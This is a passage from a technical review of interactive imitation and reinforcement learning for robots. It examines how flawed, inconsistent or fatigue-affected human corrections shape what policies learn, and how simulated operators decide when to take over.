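The team also scored each whole correction by dividing the number of steps closer to the goal it brought the robot by the number of steps it took. A perfect correction scores 1. If the ten hesitant steps in the plug episode brought the robot two steps closer to the goal, they would score 0.2. In the study, 83.0% of corrections scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the robot ended up further from the goal than when the operator took over.

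Some of those corrections may have been useful anyway. The score measures distance to the goal for a policy that already acts well, but a half-trained policy might do better from a familiar position further away than from an awkward one nearby. An operator who backs the arm off could therefore be helping it.

Other methods only assume that the operator's action is better than the policy's. The critic rated the operator's action higher in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. PVP labels every operator action as good and every overruled proposal as bad. At those rates, between 11 and 17 of the 35 pairs of labels in the plug episode would be the wrong way round. The harm may be smaller than these counts suggest, because actions with nearly equal values are easy to rank wrongly and confusing them does little damage.

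The team also made the task easier by removing rotation from the controls, so participants only had to move the gripper along three axes and open or close it. Corrections could well be worse on a real arm that also rotates.

### Two good grasps can average into a bad one

Some of the disagreement between operators and policies comes from different ways of doing the task rather than from mistakes. The trained policies often used a different solution from the operators, such as a left grasp instead of a right one, and policies and operators each succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. A sparse reward counts either solution as a success, and an operator cannot see which one the policy is heading for.

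Suppose a pan has two handles, one 10 cm to the left of its centre and one 10 cm to the right. A simple policy has to predict x, the sideways position where the gripper should close. If a share p of the training examples use the right handle and the rest use the left, the average squared error is

(1 − p)(x + 10)² + p(x − 10)²

This error is smallest at x = 10(2p − 1). With equal numbers of left and right grasps, the best prediction is x = 0, and the gripper closes over the middle of the pan, where there is no handle. The error is 100 there and 200 at either handle, so minimizing it produces a miss instead of a correct grasp.

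A few contrary corrections can make a policy fail even when every example in the log is good. If 80 examples use the left handle and an operator adds 20 perfect grasps of the right handle, the policy's prediction moves from −10 cm to −6 cm, which is 4 cm short of the left handle.

Policies that can represent several likely actions avoid reaching between the two handles, but they may still switch handles partway through a movement. They may also learn a technique that works for the operator but not for the robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. The operator can make this work, but the spoon tends to slip when the robot imitates the grasp. According to the paper, even experts find it hard to tell which demonstrations are unreliable in this way.

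Operators can also be perfectly consistent and still look inconsistent to the policy. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) argues that consistency has to hold relative to what the policy observes. An operator standing beside the robot may choose the left or right arm because of an object that the robot's cameras cannot see, so the choice looks random in the recording. In a test of this kind of problem in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the policy picked the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. When operators moved the robot's viewpoint to look for the object as part of the demonstration, the policy picked correctly every time.

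### One operator's spread, and two operators compared

Zhao and colleagues based SiLRI on their finding that operators act less consistently where a task demands precision. Their evidence came from 20 demonstrations of one task, hanging a decorative knot. They fitted a bell curve to the demonstrations and plotted its entropy, a measure of spread, along one of the recorded movements. Because these were full demonstrations, the result doesn't directly measure how consistent corrections are.

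The team tested how skill affects learning by having two people supervise training on pushing a T-shaped block into place. One knew the control system and when to step in, and the other was prone to mistakes. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average for a successful episode, and the unskilled one needed 125, about a quarter more.

SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% between 50 and 60 minutes of training, while HG-DAgger's reached 63% at 60 minutes, with a lower confidence bound of 40%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that SiLRI depends less on near-perfect corrections.

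That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Each method's average and confidence interval came from only two training runs, one by each of two operators, so the effect of skill cannot be separated from ordinary variation between runs. The success rate at any moment is an average over the last ten episodes, so a gap of 11 points amounts to about one episode in ten for each operator. Because the operators differed in both timing and steering, it is unclear which difference made HG-DAgger less stable.

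### Differences between operators

Researchers have studied mixed groups of operators mostly through full demonstrations rather than corrections. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) introduced robomimic, a set of simulated tasks that later became a standard test and that Teegavarapu and colleagues used for their study. For each task, it includes 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator and 300 from a group of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators, who contributed 50 each. The mixed set lets researchers test how well an algorithm copes with varying quality, but it combines clumsier operators with more varied styles.

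Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* that a real arm succeeded 48.6% of the time with demonstrations from one operator and 22.2% with demonstrations from three. They attribute the drop to conflicts in pace, pauses and style. If one operator pauses before closing the gripper and another does not, the recordings pair nearly identical camera images with two different instructions, stay and move.

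Their remedy is to thin out each recording before training. The method gives every stretch of movement the weight

λ₁ × distance moved + λ₂ × total acceleration

and keeps points spaced so that each stretch between them has about the same weight. A pause has almost no weight, so it disappears. Slowing down before a delicate contact involves acceleration, so more of it survives. Success rose by about 25% compared with simply keeping every third point, and the method also held up on recordings from different operators.

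In the plug episode, this would remove the operator's pause after the takeover but would probably keep the wrong nudge, which involves both distance and acceleration. The method corrects differences in pace, but it cannot identify mistaken movements.

Operators also change over time. *Hidden Variables* followed six people who collected demonstrations continuously for five to seven weeks. Their output rose from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030, roughly 2 to 4.5 times their starting rates. Beginners tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements.

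These figures measure the speed of full demonstrations, and nobody has published a similar curve for corrections. If corrections improve at a similar rate, an operator's corrections from the first and sixth weeks will differ as much as those of two different people, and a log that mixes them will have some of the same problems as one that mixes two people's corrections. Most experiments on corrections are too short to show this change. SiLRI's longest training run lasted a little over an hour.

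People's own ratings of their corrections may not be a good guide to quality. Jiang and colleagues asked people supervising a robot in simulated tunnels to rate their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices averaged 7.0 and the most experienced group 6.8, although the novices' help was no better than leaving the robot alone. The intermediate group helped much more than the novices did but averaged only 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 participants gave ratings, but an algorithm that gave more weight to confident operators would have favoured the novices over the intermediate group.

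### Abrupt jumps when a person takes over a robot hand

Some corrections go wrong at takeover even though the operator has made no mistake. If the operator's hand is open when they take control of a robot hand holding a tool, the robot hand opens too. *Hand-in-the-Loop* calls this a gesture jump. In its tests, switching directly to the operator's hand position often made the robot drop a tool or let go of a drill's trigger.

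The team's relative mapping cut the size of the jump by 99.8% on a task with a bread clip. The team also timed two operators after they had taken control, so these times exclude the jump. Each average covers five attempts.

| Task | Mapping | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place small parts | Direct | 43.9 s | 61.9 s | 18.0 s |
| Pick up and place small parts | Relative | 40.0 s | 45.6 s | 5.6 s |
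| Pick up a drill | Direct | 12.2 s | 18.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Pick up a drill | Relative | 11.0 s | 17.9 s | 6.9 s |

On the first task, the better mapping removed most of the difference between the operators, and failed grasps fell from eight to one over ten attempts. Much of the apparent difference in skill was therefore a difference in how well each person coped with the controls. On the drill, the gap did not change, and operators pressed the trigger successfully in eight of ten attempts with the relative mapping and in all ten with the direct one. The team notes that operators sometimes needed a moment to get used to the finer finger movements.

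*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a second effect of the mismatch. As the operator moves to match the robot's pose, the computer records those movements as part of the correction. The system rewinds the robot a little, aligns the operator's hand before the takeover, and blends the two hand commands over two seconds. This directly addresses one cause of the adaptation stage, whereas ROVE trains a critic to discount that stage.

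### Which flaws a policy picks up

A policy could in principle smooth out its operators' bad habits. *Hidden Variables* tested this by training four policies to move blocks with two arms. Each learned from 100 demonstrations, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80 contained pauses and detours. In those demonstrations, the robot's wrists travelled 33% further on average and its joints moved about 1.8 times as jerkily.

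| Share of recordings with detours | Wrist path in the recordings | Wrist path of the policy | Policy's time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 32.6 s |

Between the first row and the last, the path in the recordings grew by about 21 cm and the policy's path by about 19 cm, so the policy reproduced roughly 90% of the detour. It reproduced only about 45% of the extra jerk. Smoothing the recordings before training would therefore reduce jerk, about half of which the policy already removes, but leave the detours in place.

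The policy trained with 80% detours took 29% longer than the clean one. Nearly half of that slowdown had already appeared at 20% detours, although the team warns that some of its results come from single training runs. The policy's movements also became less smooth. These policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time, and the mismatch in speed where one sequence meets the next rose from 0.36 to 0.78. The team suspects that pauses and corrections make the right next movement ambiguous, so successive plans don't match. ROVE's team saw similarly hesitant movement after training with HG-DAgger.

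The test used full demonstrations, and the problem could be worse with corrections. If most takeovers of a humanoid begin with hesitation, a log of its corrections may resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top. A success rate might not reveal the problem, because a robot can take a detour and still finish.

### Why flawed corrections can still teach a lot

Despite these problems, some of the best recent results come from copying corrections. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) started with a policy that already worked some of the time and compared adding 100 full demonstrations with adding corrections from 100 attempts, collected over four rounds of HG-DAgger. Across eight tasks, the demonstrations raised success by an average of 32.7 percentage points and the corrections by 68.3. The table shows five of the tasks.

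| Task | Who made the corrective movements | Starting policy | 100 more demonstrations | 100 corrected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move strawberries (simulated) | Software | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open a fridge and pick up a radio (simulated) | Software | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang a mug | Person | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | Person | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | Person | 4% | 76% | 96% |

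This is compatible with the finding that corrections are worse than demonstrations, because Teegavarapu and colleagues scored how good each action was, while the I3L experiment measured how much a policy learned from it. A policy can learn more from even a slightly clumsy movement at the point where the robot fails than from another good demonstration of what the robot can already do, as the argument for DAgger implies.

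*Hand-in-the-Loop* found the same with robot hands. Training on an extra hour of supervised attempts, including the corrections, beat training on an extra hour of demonstrations by 19% on average over three long tasks. The gain was generally largest when operators nudged the policy's movements instead of taking over completely, which kept the data closer to what the policy would do by itself. The team still expects the corrections to contain poor recoveries and panicked movements, and lists making better use of them as an open problem.

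I3L's controls may also explain part of its success. The operator holds a pair of small motorized arms that copy the policy's movements while it runs, so their hands are already in roughly the right pose when they take over by touching a grip. On ROVE's humanoid, the operator had to match the robot's body and fingers by eye, and HG-DAgger made the policy worse. The two results fit the idea that imitating corrections works when the controls are good enough, but the robots and tasks also differed.

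Ai and colleagues also found that HG-DAgger beat Sirius and two other training methods. They ran that comparison only in simulation, where a person decided when to step in and a motion planner made the corrective movements, so it cannot show which method handles human mistakes best. In a separate test with three operators, the share of time under human control fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. At first, the second operator was in control about twice as much as the others, which would also change what a policy learned.

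### An experiment that could decide it

None of these studies separates poor corrections from inconsistent ones. To do that, researchers could save a few dozen failures of one policy, as FailPoint-X did in simulation, and have at least a dozen operators each correct every failure three times. The operators should include both novices and people who steer robots every day. Comparing the corrections of each failure would show how much each operator varies and how much operators differ from each other.

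The researchers should score each correction without a critic, for example by returning control to one fixed policy afterward and counting the steps until success, averaged over several runs. This would credit an operator for backing the arm off to a familiar position, which the reference critic may not do.

They could then train HG-DAgger, SiLRI, OHP-RL and Q-OIL on equal amounts of data from each operator alone and from a mixture of operators. If HG-DAgger did well on each operator's data but badly on the mixture, the problem would be inconsistency between operators, and a project could avoid it by using one operator or one agreed technique. If it did badly on the clumsier operators' data even without mixing, the case for using a critic would be much stronger. Only half of the sessions should use controls that follow the policy's pose, because a gap that disappears with better controls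 is weak evidence about the operators.

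## What long sessions do to the operator

Operators differ from one another, and the same operator may also perform differently from hour to hour. Most algorithms ignore changes within a session, which is reasonable only if the operator notices errors as quickly and steers as well at the end as at the start.

"Fatigue" covers several conditions that could affect an operator in different ways. The vigilance decrement means that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch. Mental fatigue can come from too much work or too little. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) calls these active and passive fatigue and treats sleepiness separately. Bodily strain includes tired arms, sore eyes and the nausea that headsets give some people.

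One training session could cause strain, overload and a vigilance decrement. While a robot learned to fold towels with HIL-SERL, the operator was in control 77% of the time, which is hard work. Near the end of a successful run, the operator mostly watches. Strain and overload would probably make the corrections worse, and a vigilance decrement would delay takeovers, so an operator could start to take over late but still correct well, or take over on time but correct poorly.

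### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British military commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Watchers looked at a clock hand that moved in regular steps over a blank background and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

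Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's (2025) review of 75 years of research. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, report an even earlier decline, mostly in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. If robot operators follow the same curve, comparing the first hour with the third would miss most of the change, because operators would already have lost most of their sharpness by the middle of the first hour.

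### Seeing less or reporting less

A tired operator who misses more errors may have become worse at seeing them or more reluctant to act on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, distinguishes between these two explanations.

Suppose the operator forms a numerical impression of how wrong each robot movement looks. This number averages 0 for harmless movements and 3 for real errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The difference between the two averages, 3, is the operator's sensitivity. The operator takes over whenever the number exceeds a threshold of 2, called the criterion.

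If the robot makes 900 harmless movements and 100 errors in an hour, the expected counts are

missed errors = 100 × Φ(criterion − sensitivity)

needless takeovers = 900 × Φ(−criterion)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The table compares a fresh operator with three tired ones.

| Operator | Sensitivity | Criterion | Missed errors | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
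| Fresh | 3 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Tired, more reluctant | 3 | 2.5 | 31 | 6 |
| Tired, less sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 31 | 20 |
| Tired, not looking 18% of the time | 3 | 2 | 31 | 17 |

All three tired operators miss the same number of errors, but they produce different data. Real errors cause 92% of the reluctant operator's takeovers, compared with 81% for the fresh operator and 78% for the less sensitive one. A method such as RLIF would get fewer penalties from the reluctant operator, and a larger share of them would correspond to real errors. EIL treats most steps without a takeover as acceptable, so with any of the tired operators it would wrongly approve 15 more errors an hour than with the fresh operator.

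The operator in the last row sees as well as ever when looking. The standard formula, applied to that operator's misses and needless takeovers, gives a sensitivity of about 2.6, which is easy to mistake for poorer perception.

With a robot, a missed error often leads to a late takeover because the error keeps growing. If a drifting plug looks 0.2 worse with every step, the operator's impression of the error reaches a criterion of 2 after ten steps and a criterion of 2.5 after 13. LfDI, which asks operators how late they were, could detect this delay, but it would get no report of an error the operator never noticed.

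### What the experiments have settled

Klein and Feltmate find good evidence that watchers become more reluctant to respond. Reviews in the 1970s repeatedly found a stricter criterion for responding, which often explained the whole decline in detections. Where sensitivity also fell, the loss was about 20%.

Researchers dispute how often sensitivity really falls. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found a loss in most of the 138 conditions it covered. Critics answered that many modern tests are so easy that watchers raise almost no false alarms even at the start. A watcher who becomes more reluctant to report a signal should produce fewer detections and fewer false alarms. If false alarms are already near zero, only the detections can drop noticeably, and the calculated sensitivity falls even if the watcher's real sensitivity has not.

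The critics tested this with a task in which people had to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for animals without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and these lures alone, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive. Other researchers objected that the critics had ignored much of the earlier literature. Later work that modelled lapses of attention directly had mixed results. One experiment found a loss of sensitivity as well as more lapses, but in a larger data set lapses explained the apparent loss. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses and near-zero false alarm rates can both make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but that it would be wrong to deny real losses altogether.

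There is even less agreement about the cause. Some theories say watching uses up a limited mental resource, while others say boredom makes the mind wander. Another account says people start a watch expecting too many signals and respond less as they learn how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies supported this last account. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still list the cause among the field's central open problems.

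The cause matters for robot training because it determines the remedy. Rest should help an operator whose mental resources have run down, but one who has correctly learned that the robot seldom fails would return with the same expectation.

### Watching a car that drives itself

Supervising an automated car is much like a robot operator's job. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people monitor a simulated automated car for hazards during a 40-minute drive. Drivers detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. By the end, they were catching 30% fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018). They also rated the job as demanding and stressful.

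In a follow-up experiment, 60 drivers had to tell dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Even in the first ten minutes, drivers got at most about 88 percent right, so fresh operators also make errors that time on watch does not explain.

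Automation seems to make the decline worse. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later comparison by Greenlee's team in which detections fell in both automated and manual driving, but only the drivers of the automated car became less sensitive and raised more false alarms. That combination would be especially bad for a learning robot, because more of its errors would pass as acceptable and more of its harmless actions would be marked as errors.

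The pattern also appears on real roads. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, timed drivers' responses to a detection task in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Performance worsened more over time with partial automation than with manual driving. Results also differed between the cars, which the team attributes to the cars' displays and controls.

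### Studies that found no decline

Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people each do two one-hour drives in a simulator at night. In one drive the car steered itself, and in the other the person steered against gusts of wind. A parked car appeared every four to six seconds, and drivers pressed a button if it stuck out into the lane, as 12% to 15% of the parked cars did.

The drivers got tired. Their average sleepiness rating rose from 2.6 on a seven-point scale to 4.7 after the automated drive and 4.3 after the manual one. Their eyes were closed more of the time as each hour went on, and their brain activity changed in ways that usually accompany fatigue. But they judged about 99% of the parked cars correctly in both drives, and their response times did not change reliably over the hour.

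Steering did get worse in the manual drive, where the car's typical distance from the centre of the lane grew by about 17%, from 0.53 metres in the first ten minutes to 0.62 in the last ten. This is perhaps the closest of these measurements to the quality of a robot operator's corrections, although holding a lane for an hour is very different from making a ten-second correction. The result suggests that control can get worse while judgement does not.

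In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, participants had to say whether the change followed a rule. Their accuracy was about 90% and showed no sign of declining, and they were if anything slightly faster towards the end.

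That result is weaker than it looks because the team left out the changes that participants missed, roughly one in ten, and a vigilance decrement would cause such misses. Participants also had a break halfway through. They did blink more often and for longer as the session went on.

People in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* kept detecting about 80% of undersea threats as they stayed awake longer. They also raised false alarms in 72% to 80% of cases where there was no threat, so the steady detection rate is weak evidence that they could tell the difference.

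McWilliams and Ward found similarly mixed results in their review of 20 studies of partly automated driving. Drivers usually reacted more slowly to emergencies as time passed. In several studies that asked drivers to pick out one kind of signal among others, though, response times did not reliably increase, possibly because frequent signals keep people alert.

These findings may not carry over to robot training. Cabrall et al. (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found that the tasks had little overlap with those used to establish the classic vigilance decrement. Robot training differs even more, because an operator watches short attempts with pauses between them instead of one unbroken scene.

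### Why a better robot is harder to watch

The frequency of errors may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In the simulated night drives, a badly parked car appeared about every 40 seconds. Some of the best-known curves of declining vigilance come from tests with about one signal every two minutes.

A robot in training moves from the first situation towards the second and beyond. If attempts last 12 seconds, as in the plug example, and the time for resetting objects is left out, the gap between failures grows like this:

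| Attempts that fail | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 24 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 20 minutes |

Early in training, the robot makes errors often enough to keep most operators alert. Later, the operator has to catch the few errors that remain, which are the ones the policy still has to learn from.

Ficarella and colleagues varied the gap between the autopilot's changes from 8 to 92 seconds and found that people responded more slowly after longer gaps. Their fitted slope implies a difference of about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest gaps. In the plug example that would be two or three steps, which is small compared with the 15-step lag, but the study did not test gaps longer than 92 seconds.

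Rare errors should also make a perfectly alert operator slower to act. Take the fresh operator with a sensitivity of 3, and suppose that this person sets the criterion so as to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a needless takeover as equally bad. If a share p of the movements are errors, the best criterion is

3/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3

because at that point an error and a harmless movement are equally likely explanations of what the operator sees. With errors in 10% of movements, the criterion is 2.23 and the operator misses 22% of them. With errors in 1%, it rises to 3.03 and the operator misses 51%. Nothing about the person has changed. A movement that looks suspicious is simply more likely to be harmless when the robot is good.

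The robot is still better off overall, with five missed errors per thousand movements rather than 22, but the operator now catches only about half of its errors. If a missed error counted ten times as much as a needless takeover, the best criterion at a 1% error rate would be 2.26, and the operator would miss only 23% of errors. Operators who follow SiLRI's procedure are instead meant to let many errors pass. Growing trust in the policy would also raise the criterion.

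Experiments show that people adjust in this direction. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 study in which the share of trials with a target ranged from 2% to 36%. Both correct detections and false alarms became less common as targets became rarer.

Rare errors are hard to study because researchers need enough of them to analyse. For this reason, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, had people judge an automated aircraft that chose wrongly 40% of the time. This is like watching a robot in the first hour of training, so we can learn little from it about watching one that fails once in 20 minutes.

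Someone usually has to put the objects back after an attempt, and this interruption may help operators stay attentive. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the drop in detections and the slowing of responses. A reset that gets the operator out of the chair might do the same, but an automated reset that lets the robot practise without a pause would remove that break.

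### Evidence from robot operators

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* bases its times to discomfort on nine sessions for each type of display. The published averages exclude four unusually short sessions as outliers, two with a 3D screen (17 and 25 minutes) and two with a headset (3 and 8 minutes). Excluding them makes both displays look better. The last column includes them.

| Display | Sessions in the published average | Published average | Average of all nine sessions |
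|---|---|---|---|
| 2D screen | 9 | 62 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 3D screen | 7 | 63 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Virtual-reality headset | 7 | 19 minutes | 16 minutes |

The headset comes last with or without the exclusions. The two screens appear tied only when the exclusions are applied, but nine sessions are too few to say that the 2D screen is better. Any real workforce would include people like those who lasted 3 and 8 minutes, and a project that relies on headsets would have to plan for them.

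Discomfort reflects bodily strain and does not show when performance starts to decline. If the vigilance decrement sets in within 15 minutes, an operator at a screen could be missing errors for 45 minutes before feeling any need to stop. An operator wearing a headset might feel discomfort before vigilance declines.

The only direct evidence of mental fatigue is weak. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) had 24 people, mostly students, move a bottle with one robot and then another, for about three minutes each. Participants rated the second turn about 15% more mentally demanding than the first, and the team suggests that longer use might be tiring. But overall workload was low and did not change, and this was the one clear difference among many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

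Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, studied where operators look. Participants watched videos of two robots at work, with three camera views of each, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They then replayed some of the moments when their gaze had shifted between views and explained why. A language model used these explanations to label further shifts and summarize what tends to catch each person's eye in an attention profile. Several people shared some patterns, while others varied by person or scene.

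Zhou and colleagues intend to build the profile once, before the robots go into service, and to design the robots' behaviour around it. They chose moments to replay only from the last five minutes of each session, so that the novelty would have worn off and participants would still remember their reasons. In the autopilot experiment, people moved their eyes less after longer waits, so a profile from a busy five minutes may not fit a quiet third hour. Building one profile at the start of a shift and another at the end would show how much it changes.

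None of these robot studies measured how takeover lag or the quality of corrections changed over the hours of a session. Teegavarapu and colleagues averaged their correction scores for each operator, and PVP's team kept its sessions short. The evidence that takeovers get later during a shift therefore comes from studies of people watching clocks and driving cars. The evidence that steering gets worse is weaker still, and comes mainly from lane-keeping in a simulator. Over weeks, operators may well improve, since the six in *Hidden Variables* at least doubled their output.

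### When fewer takeovers look like progress

Fatigue could also distort how researchers judge a robot. Many report the operator's share of control during training and treat a decline as a sign that the policy is improving. In the signal-detection example, the fresh operator takes over 104 times an hour and the reluctant one 75 times, a 28% drop even though the robot has not improved.

Testing the robot without human help after training avoids this problem, and most of the studies of learning robots include such tests. The risk is greater for decisions made during training. A team that ends a session when takeovers become rare could be stopping because the operator is tired. A method such as Q-OIL, which gives corrections less influence as they become rarer, would then reduce their influence because of fatigue rather than because the robot had improved.

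### A test with a frozen policy

In ordinary training, the policy improves while the operator tires, so nobody can tell from the log whether a change in takeovers comes from the policy or the operator. Researchers could separate these effects by freezing one policy and having at least a dozen people supervise it on a real arm for four hours. Software would push the arm off course at known moments and also add odd but harmless movements. Those movements would prompt enough needless takeovers to distinguish an operator who is reluctant to take over from one who notices less.

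Each person would do one session with an error about every 30 seconds and another, on a different day, with an error about every ten minutes. The second kind would produce only 24 errors in four hours, so each operator would have to repeat it several times. Half the sessions should include a short break every half hour.

Steering needs to be measured separately. Once an hour, the researchers would return the arm to the same few saved failures and ask the operator to correct each one, with a warning beforehand so that alertness matters less. The score would again be the number of steps a fixed policy then needs to succeed.

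Finally, the researchers could train HG-DAgger and RLIF on equal numbers of takeovers from the first and last hours. If the resulting policies performed equally well, algorithms could keep assuming that the operator's performance stays constant. If takeovers came later but steering did not get worse, the corrections would still be worth copying, but the steps that a tired operator let pass should no longer count as acceptable. If steering did get worse, that would be a reason to shorten shifts or let a critic judge the late corrections. If the decline appeared only when errors were ten minutes apart, the length of the shift would matter less than how often the robot erred, and the operator would need the most help when the policy was nearly finished.

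## Whether simulated operators predict results with real ones

Testing a dozen people over four-hour sessions is expensive, so most comparisons of these learning methods use a program in place of the operator. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL with only four people and still needed 48 training runs, and any change to a method would require new ones. A program can supervise as many runs as the computers allow. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that researchers can set exactly how accurate and available a simulated user is. Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors because it is hard to control precisely when real people step in.

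The risk is that the method that wins is the one that suits the program.

### How programs decide when to take over

One recipe compares actions. Luo and colleagues, who proposed RLIF, gave their simulated operator a reference critic Q and a separate policy for making corrections. The program takes over with probability 0.95 if

0.97 × Q(s, operator's action) > Q(s, robot's action)

and with probability 0.05 otherwise. With a sparse reward and γ at 0.99, three wasted steps lower an action's score to 0.99³, or about 0.97, of the best one, so the program objects only to actions that waste more than three steps. The 5% chance of a needless takeover also adds up. Over the 40 harmless steps at the start of the plug episode, the program would step in at least once in about 87% of attempts.

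Other programs take over at random. The RLIF team's program controls about 30% of the steps by waiting one to ten steps, taking over for one to five, and repeating. These takeovers carry no information about the robot's mistakes, so they are a useful baseline.

Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulated operator decides when to take over using a probabilistic choice rule that is central to their own method, MILE. The rule makes a takeover more likely as the robot's expected behaviour gets worse. The simulated operator corrects with an expert policy, and a clone of the weak policy represents what it expects the robot to do. Korkmaz and Bıyık adjusted the modelled effort of taking over so that the simulated operator controlled less than 30% of the steps, somewhat below the rate they saw in people.

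In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used a driving simulator with a programmed operator that predicts the next second of driving and takes over if the car would crash, leave the road or go too slowly. This operator acts before the accident, so the test includes none of the late takeovers that real operators make.

### How programs imitate poor corrections

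The simplest way to simulate an imperfect corrector is to add noise to good corrections, for example by replacing some with random actions, as the ICoPro team did. The alternative is to use a partly trained policy as the corrector. The RLIF team trained correctors on small datasets until they reached the desired level of skill. Teegavarapu and colleagues saved a policy partway through training, when it succeeded 50% to 70% of the time, to match the success rates in their experiments with people.

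The choice matters because random errors average out. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 affects 100 corrections in the same situation, their average is typically off by only 0.03, and a policy that copies them learns nearly the right action. If the corrections come from a half-trained policy that always steers 0.3 too far left, their average is still off by 0.3. Tests that use noise therefore favor methods that copy corrections.

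People hesitate at the start of a correction while they line up their hand with the robot, and neither kind of program reproduces this. Teegavarapu and colleagues drew the lengths of their simulated corrections from the shortest three quarters of human corrections. This leaves out the longest corrections, which can mislead a critic, according to the HIL-SERL paper.

### A rule based on progress

Because people in their study tended to step in after progress had stalled, Teegavarapu and colleagues based their own simulated operator on progress. The probability of a takeover at step t is

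α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ

β otherwise

V\* is again the value of a situation, k is the number of steps to look back, and δ is the smallest rise in value that counts as progress. The next table uses invented settings of k = 3, δ = 0.005, α = 50% and β = 5%. With γ at 0.99, the value is 0.99 raised to the number of steps left.

| Step | Steps left to the goal | Value | Change over three steps | Chance of a takeover |
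|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.547 | | |
| 1 | 59 | 0.553 | | |
| 2 | 58 | 0.558 | | |
| 3 | 57 | 0.564 | +0.017 | 5% |
| 4 | 57 | 0.564 | +0.011 | 5% |
| 5 | 58 | 0.558 | 0.000 | 50% |
| 6 | 59 | 0.553 | −0.011 | 50% |
| 7 | 60 | 0.547 | −0.017 | 50% |

The arm stalls after step 3 and then drifts away from the goal. By step 7, there is an 89% chance that the program has taken over. Under RLIF's rule, the program would step in only by chance, so the arm could drift until time ran out. Each action wastes two steps, so its value is 0.99², or 98%, of the best action's value, which is above the 97% limit.

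To fit the real settings, the team tried every k from 1 to 32 and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, then chose the combination with the best F1 score, which is high only if a rule predicts most real takeovers without raising many false alarms. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a rule that never predicted a takeover would be right more than 90% of the time. On held-out recordings, the progress rule's precision and recall give an F1 score of 0.27, compared with 0.18 for a rule based on single actions and 0.08 for random guessing.

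The fitted rule comes from the human study and detects a drop in value of more than 0.158 over nine steps, with α = 0.599 and β = 0.377. The drift in the table would not count as a stall, because it lowers the value by only about 0.05 over nine steps. The probabilities also look too high, since the held-out results imply that people took over at about 18% of the steps where the rule detects a setback and at about 5% of the others. If the program draws at every step with a probability of 0.377, then about three times out of four it will interrupt within three steps even when the robot is doing well.

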